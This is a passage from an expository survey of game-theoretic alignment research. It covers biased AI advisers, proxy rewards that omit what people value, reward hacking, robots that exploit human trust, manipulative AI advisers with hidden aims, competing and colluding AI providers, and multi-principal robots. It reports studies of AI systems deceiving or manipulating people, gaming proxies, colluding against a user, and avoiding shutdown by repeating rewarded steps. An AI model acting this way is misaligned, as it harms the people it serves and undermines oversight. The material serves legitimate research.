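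A human who knows this habit can subtract b from the advice and make no error, while one who follows the advice without knowing it makes a squared error of b², which is still less than in equilibrium. So at present a small bias in the payoff given to such a model appears to do little harm in this game.

The models' honesty doesn't seem to come from a failure to understand the game. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the best equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Four models without extended reasoning almost never named one. The models may have remembered the textbook formula, which is probably in their training data.

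But the models had nothing to gain from being vague in this experiment. The listener was a statistical procedure that learned what each message meant from the model's messages. With such a listener, a model that always exaggerates by the same amount has a loss of b², and reporting the equilibrium intervals instead increases that loss. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness would reduce their loss. A model trained on a human's actual responses would have a different incentive, because once the human subtracts b from its messages, the model gains by adding 2b.

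It is unclear where such training would lead. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) analyses advisers that learn by reinforcement. It proves a lower bound on welfare when interests are aligned, and shows that when they differ, payoffs can exceed those of the best equilibrium, so learning doesn't have to end with the adviser reporting only vague intervals.

All these calculations also assume that the adviser's preferences are close to the human's. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a designer who doesn't know whether an AI is aligned and can only choose what information to let it use. The misaligned AI sends each message as often as an aligned one would. For example, if a third of patients need treatment, it could recommend treating a third of patients but pick the wrong ones, and counting its recommendations would not expose it.

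### A shared potential

Two players' incentives can also move together without their payoffs being nearly equal. In a *potential game* there is a function Φ of both policies, called the *potential*, such that whenever one player switches policy alone, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each payoff is then the potential plus a private remainder that the player cannot influence:

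u(h, r) = Φ(h, r) + D_H(r) and v(h, r) = Φ(h, r) + D_R(h).

In a common-payoff game, Φ is the shared payoff and both remainders are zero.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, apply this idea to a robot that repeatedly chooses whether to act alone or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or check. If the robot switches from asking to acting in one situation and the human keeps the same policy, the robot's remainder doesn't change, because it depends only on her policy. The robot therefore benefits only if Φ rises. The human's payoff changes by the rise in Φ plus any change in her own remainder. Overman and Bayati assume that her remainder never falls when the robot stops asking, so a switch that benefits the robot cannot harm her, and neither can a series of such switches.

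The assumption about the remainder is essential, because players can share a potential without sharing interests. The two friends' prisoner's dilemma, in true payoffs, is a potential game because defecting always raises a player's payoff by 1 (from 3 to 4, or from 0 to 1). We can therefore set Φ to the number of players who defect, which is highest when both do. If a robot starts to defect against a cooperating human, Φ rises by 1, but the human's remainder falls by 4, so her payoff drops from 3 to 0.

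Overman and Bayati also describe a setting in which their assumption holds even though the rewards differ. When the robot asks, the human can only allow the action or shut the robot down. Shutting it down gives both a payoff of 0, and answering takes up the human's time. Suppose answering lowers her payoff by 1 and she shuts the robot down half the time. If the action is worth 4 to the robot and 6 to her, acting without asking raises the robot's payoff by 2 on average and hers by 3 + 1 = 4.

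This setting also requires every action to be worth at least as much to her as to the robot. If the action were worth −6 to her, the robot would still gain 2 by not asking, while she would lose 3 and save 1. The requirement therefore excludes the actions she most needs to be asked about.

### When the reward is almost shared

Overman and Bayati's most useful result for slight misalignment needs neither an exact potential nor the assumption about remainders. At each step, each player receives a shared reward plus a private part between −κ and κ. With a discount factor of γ, a player's private parts add up to at most

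κ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = κ/(1 − γ)

in either direction. A change of policy can therefore raise the robot's private total by at most 2κ/(1 − γ), and the robot can gain from the change only if the shared total falls by no more than that. The human's private total can fall by another 2κ/(1 − γ). So if the robot switches from asking to acting in one situation and doesn't lose by it, she loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ).

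With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.04/0.01 = 4. If her reward is between 0 and 1 at every step, her total can be at most 100, so she loses at most 4% of that. With κ = 0.25, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because she could never lose more than that. Changing γ doesn't help, since the bound is always 4κ times the largest possible total.

The bound follows from the same 2δ argument, because the two players' totals differ by at most δ = 2κ/(1 − γ). If her reward has no private part, δ and the bound are half as large.

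A single decision can cause the whole loss if it affects every later step. Suppose the robot chooses a supplier for good, and κ is 0.01:

| Reward per step | Shared part | Human's total | Robot's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supplier B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The robot is indifferent, so it may choose B. If it does, the human loses 0.04 at every step, which adds up to a discounted loss of 4 when γ is 0.99.

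### One change or a whole equilibrium

The bound of 4κ/(1 − γ) applies while the human keeps her policy fixed. Under that condition, losses don't accumulate. After any number of changes that each benefit the robot, its payoff is still at least what it was at the start, so the same bound applies to all the changes together. Once she responds, each response can open the way for another small loss. In the file-version game, the same bonus of 0.12 leads to very different payoffs depending on what the players do:

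| Situation | Human's payoff |
|---|---|
| Both use version 0 | 10 |
| The robot makes its best change and she doesn't respond | 9.89 |
| She commits to version 0 and the robot best-responds | 9.89 |
| Both use the same version, and neither can gain more than 0.01 by switching | 5 to 10 |
| Exact equilibrium | 5 |

So neither a guarantee about one change nor the fact that the optimum is nearly an equilibrium rules out a poor equilibrium. We know more about the fertiliser game because Sobel and Crawford describe all its equilibria. The best of them improves steadily as the bias shrinks, but babbling remains an equilibrium however small the bias is.

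Real people would probably not go through fifty upgrades for a gain of 0.01 each. Someone who ignores such small gains would stay at version 0 and get 9.89. The slide is more likely with a robot whose training picks up tiny advantages and a human who adapts each time because adapting is slightly easier than resisting. She can stop the slide at any point by refusing to adapt, but only if she notices where the small steps lead.

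All these bounds require the payoffs to be close in every outcome. If the robot's reward omits something the human cares about, it may match hers in nearly every situation but differ greatly in the few where that thing is at stake, which makes δ large.

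## A robot rewarded for the wrong thing, and a human who does not know it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that a robot whose reward omits something the human values can first help her and then harm her without limit. She can also lose because she misjudges the robot's goal, especially if the robot takes her mistake into account when it plans.

### A budget with one item missing

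In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, called attributes, that measure things the human cares about. Her payoff U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so the state must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The human can't change the world herself. She gives the robot a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the state to maximize this reward.

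Suppose the robot manages a household's money. Let x be the thousands of dollars spent on the house and y the thousands in savings, where a negative y means debt. The sum x + y can't exceed 6. The human's payoff is 10 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, so each extra thousand spent or saved helps less than the one before, and each extra thousand of debt hurts more. The robot's reward is just x. At the start, all the money is in savings.

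| Spent on the house (x) | Savings (y) | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.75 |
| 6 | 0 | 8.98 |
| 8 | −2 | 6.00 |
| 10 | −4 | −6.00 |
| 12 | −6 | −54.00 |

The first thousand spent on the house adds 0.5 to her payoff, and taking it out of savings subtracts only 0.016. At x = 3 the two effects balance. The ninth thousand adds 0.002, and the extra debt subtracts 4. But the proxy rises by 1 with each thousand spent, so the robot keeps borrowing.

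Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the state settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could raise the proxy by taking a little more from it. This outcome doesn't always harm the human. If nobody lends to the household, the robot stops at y = 0 and the human is back at 8.98, where she began. If the bank also locks away the last thousand of savings, the robot helps her, and she ends with 9.47.

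The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. For every payoff level u, the possible states that give the human at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or bad for her. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it covers leaves her at or below u, however low u is. If the set is not compact for some u, there is a proxy that the robot can raise as far as possible while her payoff keeps returning to u or more.

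In the household, her payoff is at least 0 only if 2⁻ʸ is at most 10, so y must be above −3.33 and x below 9.33. A robot with enough credit will eventually push x past 9.33, and her payoff will then be negative. The same argument works for any other payoff level. It would fail if each thousand spent on the house were always worth 2 to her and each thousand saved worth 1, because she would then gain from borrowing forever.

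Diminishing returns are therefore central. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the payoff gained per unit of resources, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). The sets are compact if three conditions hold: each attribute's sensitivity never rises, and tends to zero, as the attribute grows; U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute; and the resources needed for one more unit of an attribute never fall below a fixed minimum.

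Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The designers' payoff is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100, but the system's proxy reward covers only the first two. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a payoff of 16, and none can fall below zero. As the system raises revenue and engagement together, the payoff climbs to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found an eventual loss whichever two attributes the proxy covered.

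*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which optimising the proxy is still catastrophic. In the household example, a proxy of 2x + y includes the savings, but moving a thousand from savings to the house always raises the proxy by 1, so the robot still borrows without limit.

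The human is safer if the robot's reward counts debt as hers does, even if it also includes a bonus for spending. Suppose the robot's reward is her full payoff plus a bonus for each thousand dollars spent on the house. With a bonus of 1, the robot stops at a debt of about $540, which gives her a payoff of 8.54. With a bonus of 10, it stops at about $3,850, which gives her −4.43. Her loss grows with the bonus but is finite for any given bonus, because the harm from debt eventually outweighs the bonus.

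### Freezing what the reward omits, or revising it

One remedy is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged. If the proxy is the human's payoff with those attributes fixed at their current values, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain for her. Suppose the household has 4 in savings and 2 in unassigned cash. Spending the cash on the house raises her payoff from 8.94 to 9.69 without touching the savings. But if all 6 are in savings, the robot can do nothing. It is harder to build a robot that avoids affecting a long and partly unknown list of things.

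The other remedy is to let the human revise the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might sacrifice any amount of savings for a tiny improvement to the house before she can react. The best guarantee then comes from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which reduces the omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the proxy. They also assume that U and C are smooth, with U concave and C convex.

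If the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any improvement the efficient robot makes near the current state also improves the human's payoff. She has to update the proxy before the robot moves too far. In the household, she should reward spending on the house until x = 3 and then stop, which gives her a payoff of 9.75. If the robot spends 8 before she first checks, her payoff has already fallen to 6.00. Whether the proxy harms her therefore depends on how fast the robot works and how often she checks.

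Even if the human checks frequently, the guarantee can stop holding before she reaches the optimum. Suppose there are four attributes with a fixed total, each contributing −2⁻ˢ to her payoff, where s is the attribute's value, and a proxy can cover only two of them. When the values are 1, 1, 1 and 5, her payoff is equally sensitive to the first three. A robot rewarded for the first two should take from the fourth, but it might take from the third, which would hurt her.

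Combining the remedies solves this. At each step the proxy covers the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. The values go from 1, 1, 1, 5 to 3, 1, 1, 3, then to 2, 2, 1, 3, and finally to 2, 2, 2, 2, which is the optimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method always converges to an optimum under their assumptions. The method demands a lot of the human, who must see every attribute and know how much each matters. In their own example, the designers leave out community well-being because it is hard to measure.

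Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare gaps in a robot's reward to gaps in a contract, and point out that much of what fills the gaps in a contract lies outside it. Someone paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if nobody mentioned vases, because of law, custom and conscience. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also cite an economic result that weaker incentives can be better when part of a job is hard to measure. For example, a teacher on a fixed salary has less reason to teach to the test than one whose pay depends on test scores. Revising a proxy reward resembles renegotiating a contract, which an employer often has to pay for. A robot that could anticipate the revision might withhold information to keep its current reward, and the second remedy assumes that it doesn't.

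*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the same economics to the evaluation of AI agents. An agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which affect its score. Suppose the designer values two aspects equally, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the agent gives the unscored aspect half the weight it gives the scored one, it splits 100 units of effort 80 to 20 instead of evenly, and total quality falls from 14.1 to 13.4. The loss is modest because quality can't fall below zero, whereas the household's debt can grow indefinitely.

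Wang and Huang expect the problem to worsen as agents get more tools, because every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one aspect of quality to check, 3 tools have 6 aspects, 10 have 55 and 100 have 5,050. Designers who can check two aspects per tool would cover everything with 3 tools, 36% with 10 and 4% with 100. The argument is weaker if one test of the finished work can catch many bad interactions, as running a program often does. Wang and Huang also call reward hacking inevitable under any training method, but they assume that the score pulls the agent away from the designer's goal.

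### When a step towards the goal earns a reward

A proxy can also go wrong by including something that the human wants only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but eat them to stay healthy. If she eats them for her health, she might prefer a healthier kind of ice cream, but an assistant that thinks she likes vegetables will keep cooking them.

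They use a three-state model to show how little confusion is needed. Suppose, for example, that a robot photographs a rare event in the night sky. It waits for a clear sky, which has a 1% chance of appearing at each step, and earns a reward of 0 per step while it waits. It then sets up the telescope, for a reward of −1, and takes the picture, for a reward of 1,000. Then it waits again. A full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. The robot can also leave the telescope set up and never take the picture, which earns −1 per step.

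Having the telescope ready has a high *value*, meaning that it leads to high rewards later, even though its own reward is negative. Let the proxy be (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value, so that β measures how much value is confused with reward. At β = 2%, the proxy reward is 0 for waiting, about 18.6 for having the telescope ready and about 1,000 for the picture. A robot that takes pictures averages about 10 per step in proxy reward, while one that only keeps the telescope ready gets 18.6. The robot maximizing the proxy therefore never takes a picture, and the human's average reward falls from 9.8 to −1. This happens once β exceeds about 1.1%.

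At every step, the proxy is within 20 of the true reward, on a scale that goes up to 1,000. The earlier bound for nearly equal payoffs still holds, but it doesn't help here because the best average is only 9.8. The task is so sensitive to small differences in reward because the robot can't return quickly to the high-reward state and can stay as long as it likes in a state that is valuable only for what comes next.

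This confusion can easily arise when a system learns a reward from people's choices. People tend to prefer a clip that ends in a promising position, but the standard method assumes they judge only the rewards within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the method learns the value instead of the reward, which corresponds to β = 100%. The robot then never takes the picture if it is worth more than about 1.01. In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

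Marklund and colleagues also describe a perverse reason for a robot to avoid being shut down. If people want the robot to shut down and the proxy rewards steps towards shutting down, the robot can get more reward by repeating those steps and staying on.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state model, and they doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value. Rewarding progress doesn't have to be harmful, since a method from 1999, which they cite, adds such rewards without changing which policies are best. But a designer who uses it has to know which part of the reward is for progress, and learning from choices doesn't identify that part.

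### A robot that knows she is guessing

A robot with a bad proxy reward can do harm without considering what the human believes. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) study a robot that takes those beliefs into account. The robot knows both players' payoffs, while the human knows only her own and learns about the robot's payoffs by watching it.

In Losey and Sadigh's example, a human and a robot set a table in two turns. In each turn, one of them can bring up to two plates. Both get 1 for each plate on the table at the end. Bringing n plates in a turn reduces the human's payoff by 0.25n² and the robot's by θn². Only the robot knows that θ is 0.2. A second plate in a turn adds 1 to the payoff of the player who brings it and subtracts three times that player's effort weight (0.25 or θ), so it is worthwhile only if the weight is below 1/3. When both weights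 are below 1/3, as they are here, Losey and Sadigh assume that the players settle on the equilibrium in which the robot brings the plates.

If the human knows θ, the robot brings two plates each turn. The robot gets 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 and the human gets 4.

Now suppose she doesn't know θ but trusts the robot, meaning she assumes it acts as if she did know. The robot brings one plate. A robot acting that way would bring one plate only if θ were between 1/3 and 1, so if she initially thought every value from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, her estimate of θ is now 2/3. She concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates herself. The robot gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and she gets 3 − 1 = 2.

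A fully rational human knows that the robot may be misleading her. If she would respond to one plate by bringing two, the robot gains by bringing one when 3 − θ > 4 − 8θ, that is, when θ > 1/7. She can therefore infer from a single plate only that θ is between 1/7 and 1. With the same prior belief, her estimate of θ is 4/7, which is still above 1/3, so she brings two plates. If she had started out fairly sure that θ was low, her estimate would stay below 1/3 and the trick would fail.

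| What the human believes | Robot's plates | Human's plates | Robot's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows θ | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Rational, thinks θ is probably low | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Rational, has little idea of θ | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting, with either prior | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The two payoff functions are the same in every row, so her loss of 2 comes entirely from what she believes. Suspicion helps her only if she already has some idea of what the robot can do. She could also protect herself by committing to carry nothing, since the robot would then do best to bring all four plates.

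This kind of influence can also help the human. Losey and Sadigh simulated a human and a robot pushing a table towards a goal. The human at first greatly underestimated how heavily the robot's reward penalized effort. A robot that took her trust into account first pulled the table away from the goal, which convinced her to take over. Both players did better than when the robot acted as if she knew its payoff. The robot's exaggeration probably offset her mistake, since she would otherwise have waited for help that wasn't coming. With simulated people who didn't learn from the robot's actions, pulling the table back was wasted effort, and simpler robots sometimes did better.

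They then asked ten volunteers to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help, five times with each of two robots. The first robot always pushed the pendulum towards upright. The second, which was also supposed to get people involved, first pushed it off balance. People worked significantly more with the second robot, but the pendulum stayed upright for significantly less time. Both robots had the goal of keeping the pendulum upright, but volunteers agreed less that the second robot wanted to do so, rating their agreement at 3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.60 for the first. Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.45 for the first and 5.05 for the second).

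The study shows that a robot can give people a false idea of its goal without their noticing, but it doesn't show that they were worse off. Losey and Sadigh suggest using such robots in rehabilitation, where patients often get too much help. A patient who would rather rest might then score lower on the payoff that predicts her choices but higher on the one that measures her welfare.

### Whether people catch on

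Five trials give people little time to work out what a robot is doing. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each meet an autonomous car 36 times. Participants scored points for progress along the road, while the car earned more reward when they were slower. The car planned each encounter as a leader-follower game, assuming people would respond the same way every time. At first, people slowed down or gave way. By the end, the online participants passed the car more often and those in the simulator got significantly further.

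A robot can keep its influence if people can't predict what it will do. In another experiment, 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone. A drone that switched at random between giving way early and giving way late had to back off less than one with a fixed rule, and it still influenced people after 25 encounters. But randomness alone may not be enough. With 20 drivers, adding random noise to the car's movements didn't preserve its influence over 30 encounters in each setting, but planning for how the drivers would adapt did preserve it.

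People trust a robot less when it is unpredictable. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, had 30 people drive in a simulator while a robot car merged into their lane, 20 times with each of three controllers. Drivers increasingly refused to let the car in when it was predictable and accommodating. They kept giving way when it was unpredictable, but their median trust rating was 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the predictable car. A car that switched between the two styles got drivers to give way about as well as the unpredictable one and had a median trust rating of 3.

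In their simulations, Mun and colleagues also found that a predictable but assertive car had no more influence than a predictable and accommodating one. This seems to contradict the leader-follower model, in which a visible commitment to go first should make the other driver give way. But they had programmed their simulated drivers to turn aggressive whenever the car became predictable, so the result is weak evidence about real people.

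People seem to be much worse at detecting a hidden goal in advice. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral AI adviser, one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, or one that had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. Each person considered three hypothetical decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In decisions about money, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the adviser that had only the hidden aim and 28% with the neutral one (62% and 36% according to the abstract). In emotional decisions, the rates were 42% and 13%. Adding the tactics made hardly any difference.

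Most people still found the second adviser helpful. In decisions about money, 87% did, compared with 98% for the neutral adviser. Only 13% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, but more may have had suspicions, because Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about this directly.

At first, neither the drivers nor the people seeking advice knew that they faced a system whose goal conflicted with their own. But the drivers met the same car again, could see how each encounter turned out and could refuse to give way. The people who took bad advice never experienced the consequences of their choices, so they had much less to learn from. They were like the human who delegates to a robot without knowing about its bonus, except that she would at least find the errors in her accounts.

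A human who discovers the problem must also be able to act on it in time. If the human in the household example first sees a statement when the debt has reached $6,000, she can prevent further borrowing by switching the robot off, but her payoff is already −54.

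## Several AIs serving one person, and one robot serving several people

Someone who suspects that an AI has a hidden aim can consult another. If the second AI has a different aim, it may gain by telling the person what the first left out. When one robot serves several people who want different things, the people may gain by misleading the robot.

### Advisers that compete

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a human who can consult several AIs, none of which shares her payoff. Each provider first commits to a *conversation rule*, which fixes how its AI responds to anything she might say. Releasing a model with fixed weights is a commitment of this kind. The human sees all the rules and chooses how to question the AIs and how to act on their answers. The AIs then learn facts about the case that she doesn't know, she talks with them, and she acts.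 Every payoff depends only on her action and the true state of the world. This is a leader-follower game with several providers as leaders, whose rules must form a Nash equilibrium.

The argument relies on a condition about the providers as a group. Let u(a, y) be the human's payoff from action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the payoff of provider i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

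|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. In words, some weighted mix of the providers' payoffs is within ε of hers. She doesn't need to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AIs each favour their own sponsor's drugs. Suppose 40% of patients need drug A and 60% need drug B, and the doctor's payoff u is 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Company A's AI has the payoff u + z and company B's has u − z, where z is 0.8 if the doctor prescribes A and −0.8 if she prescribes B. The average of the two payoffs is exactly u, so ε is zero, although each AI's payoff is highest when every patient gets its company's drug.

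If A's AI is the only one available, its best rule is to recommend A to everyone who needs it and to two thirds of those who need B. Its recommendations of A are then right half the time, which is just enough for the doctor to follow them. She picks the right drug for 60% of patients, no more than if she had prescribed B to everyone without advice. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a lone adviser of this kind in a game where the human guesses a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and the AI's goal is for her to guess 1 as often as possible. They prove that advice from an AI using its best rule increases her expected number of correct guesses by at most 50%, and not at all if the bits are independent. In one example with six correlated bits, the increase is 26%.

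Now add company B's AI, which at first says nothing.

| | Doctor | A's AI | B's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's AI slants its advice, B's is silent | 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| Either AI reveals which drug is right | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.16 |

B's AI gains 1.04 by revealing the truth, so the first row is not an equilibrium. The same holds for every outcome in which the doctor gets less than 1. Because z cancels out, the two AIs' gains from revealing the truth add up to twice the doctor's gain, so at least one AI must gain. If both AIs reveal everything, neither can change the outcome alone, so that is an equilibrium.

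A cheap-talk game, by contrast, always has an equilibrium in which the biased adviser babbles, sending messages that convey no information. In the doctor example, if both AIs were silent, the doctor would prescribe B to everyone. A's AI could then raise its payoff from −0.2 to 0.84 by committing to tell the truth, because the commitment would make the doctor believe it. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that cheap talk may become the better model as AI agents change more over time.

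### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three theorems that hold in every Nash equilibrium among the providers. All three require the mix condition, and payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

If a perfectly aligned AI could lead the human to the best action given everything she and the AIs know, the first result guarantees her at least the payoff she would get with that AI, minus 2ε. The proof generalises the doctor example. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the aligned AI's rule, so the weighted sum of the providers' payoffs is at least as high as it would be after a switch. Replacing this sum with the human's payoff introduces an error of at most ε on each side of the inequality, which gives the 2ε.

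The second theorem allows for a less strategic human. In each round she honestly reports how good she expects each action to be, and at the end, like the noisy teacher of the kitchen robot, she is more likely to choose an action the better it looks. The theorem also requires that her information and the AIs' overlap, so that learning one makes the other less useful. Her payoff is then close to the best possible, but the gap includes an error that shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. Even with ε at zero and only two actions, the conversation must last more than 10¹⁵ rounds before the error terms add up to less than 1, which is the whole range of payoffs. The argument therefore still holds in principle when the human makes some errors, but the theorem guarantees nothing about conversations of realistic length.

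In the third theorem, which is the most practical, the human evaluates all the AIs and uses only the one that gives her the highest expected payoff. She gets at least what a perfectly aligned AI would give her, minus 2ε, with no further assumptions about who knows what. In the doctor example, if A's AI wins the contract with slanted advice, B's AI can win it by slanting its own advice slightly less, and so on until neither slants at all.

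Collina and colleagues simulated this last game with up to six AIs, three to five states and three to nine actions. The human's payoff never fell below the guaranteed level and was usually higher, though it sometimes matched that level exactly. In most cases, adding a second AI was enough to improve the payoff significantly.

### How good is the mix?

To test the mix condition, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset and treated its scores as the human's payoffs. They produced 100 differently misaligned AIs by rewording the prompt. The best weighted mix had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single AI. When they replaced the simulated human with average human film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, the reduction was 71%, or 75% if the weights didn't have to add up to 1. They also compared nine language models with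 real people's answers to opinion polls, using 50 people for each survey. Again, the best mix came closer to a person's answers than any single model did.

These results make the condition plausible, but they don't measure ε. The theorems require the mix to be close for every action and state that could matter, whereas a mean squared error can be low even if the mix is badly wrong in a few cases. These might be the cases where the providers have the most to gain.

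Developers may all be aiming at the human's payoff and missing it in different directions, which is one reason to expect a good mix. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, a simple average of enough AIs will be accurate. With ten actions and ten states, Collina and colleagues' formula requires 415 AIs to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. Far fewer companies train leading models, and they use similar data and methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. In the film test, the simple average did worse than the best single AI, which suggests that the errors did not cancel out.

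No mix can remove a bias that all the AIs share. Suppose both drug companies gain 0.4 from any prescription. Leaving aside the choice of brand, 80% of patients need a drug, which is worth 1 to them, and the others lose 0.3 if they take one. The doctor gets 0.8 on average if she knows who needs a drug, and 0.74 if she prescribes one to everyone. Each AI gets 1.12 in the first case and 1.14 in the second. Silence from both AIs is therefore an equilibrium, and adding a third AI with the same bias would not change that. The theorems still hold, with ε = 0.2, but they guarantee only that she loses no more than 0.4.

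### Collusion and isolation

The proofs assume only that no provider gains by acting alone, so they don't cover providers that make deals. In the original doctor example, a deal would not be worthwhile because company A's gain would be too small to make up for company B's loss. If B's AI kept silent while A's slanted its advice, A would gain 0.24 compared with the truth and B would lose 1.04.

Suppose instead that A has three times as much at stake, so that its AI's payoff is u + 3z. Weights of 1/4 and 3/4 still recover u exactly, and the theorems still guarantee the doctor a payoff of 1. But if B's AI stays silent, company A gains 1.52 and company B still loses 1.04. If these payoffs are in money, A can pay B 1.2 to keep its AI silent. Both companies are then better off, and the doctor's payoff is back to 0.6. Yachbes and Tardos cite work by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica,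 who identified conditions under which competing advisers reveal at least as much as colluding ones. Those conditions concern what the advisers can reveal, and a regulator would also have to look for payments between them.

The guarantee can also fail if the providers ignore each other. In an example from Collina and colleagues, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets the same payoff as the judge if the verdict is "guilty", the defence lawyer gets it if the verdict is "not guilty", and the other lawyer gets 0. Their payoffs add up to the judge's, so the mix condition holds.

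Suppose each lawyer uses the rule that would be best if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor says nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" whenever that is true and half the time when it isn't, so that the judge, who acquits when the evidence is evenly balanced, always acquits on hearing it. The judge's expected payoff is

2/3 × (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) + 1/3 × 2 = 5/3,

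compared with 2 for a judge who knows the truth. Convicting everyone without hearing either lawyer would also give 5/3, so the advice is worthless even though the judge hears both sides. These rules are not an equilibrium, because the prosecutor could double its payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 by revealing the truth. It could gain even more at first by also calling some innocent defendants guilty, but the first theorem guarantees that the judge gets 2 once neither lawyer can gain by switching.

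So consulting several AIs with opposing biases is not enough by itself. Their developers, or the AIs themselves, also have to notice what the others tell the human and respond to it. This is difficult. Hossain and colleagues proved in 2024 that computing even one adviser's best response is NP-hard in general. The human has the least to do under the third theorem, since she only has to compare how well she does with each AI. But people who received harmful advice in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues mostly rated it as helpful, and a human who judges AIs by such impressions will not pick the best one.

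### One robot with several people to please

In an ordinary assistance game, the human and the robot share a payoff, so the human has no reason to mislead the robot. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that serves several people and maximises an aggregate of their payoffs, such as the sum. The robot's payoff can't equal everyone's because people want different things.

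For example, suppose a robot cooks one dinner for two people. The first values curry at 0.6, pasta at 0.4 and salad at 0. The second values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. If both report these values honestly, the totals are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so the robot makes pasta. If only the first person exaggerates, claiming to value curry at 1 and the other dishes at 0, the totals become 1, 0.4 and 0.6, and the robot makes curry. If both exaggerate this way, curry and salad tie and the robot picks one at random.

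| | Second person honest | Second person exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First person honest** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.6 |
| **First person exaggerates** | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Each person does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.3 instead of the 0.4 they would get if neither exaggerated. The two people face this prisoner's dilemma because the robot tries to be fair to both.

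A cleverer way of combining the reports would not solve the problem in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then either one person decides the outcome or only two outcomes are possible. He showed in 1978 that a procedure involving chance can meet the same condition only if it is a lottery over procedures of roughly these two kinds. Fickinger and colleagues point out that both results apply to a robot that learns from demonstrations, as long as the demonstrations themselves matter little to the people who give them. The robot could remove any reason to lie by picking a person at random and cooking their favourite dish. But the two people would then never get pasta, and their total would be 0.6 instead of 0.8.

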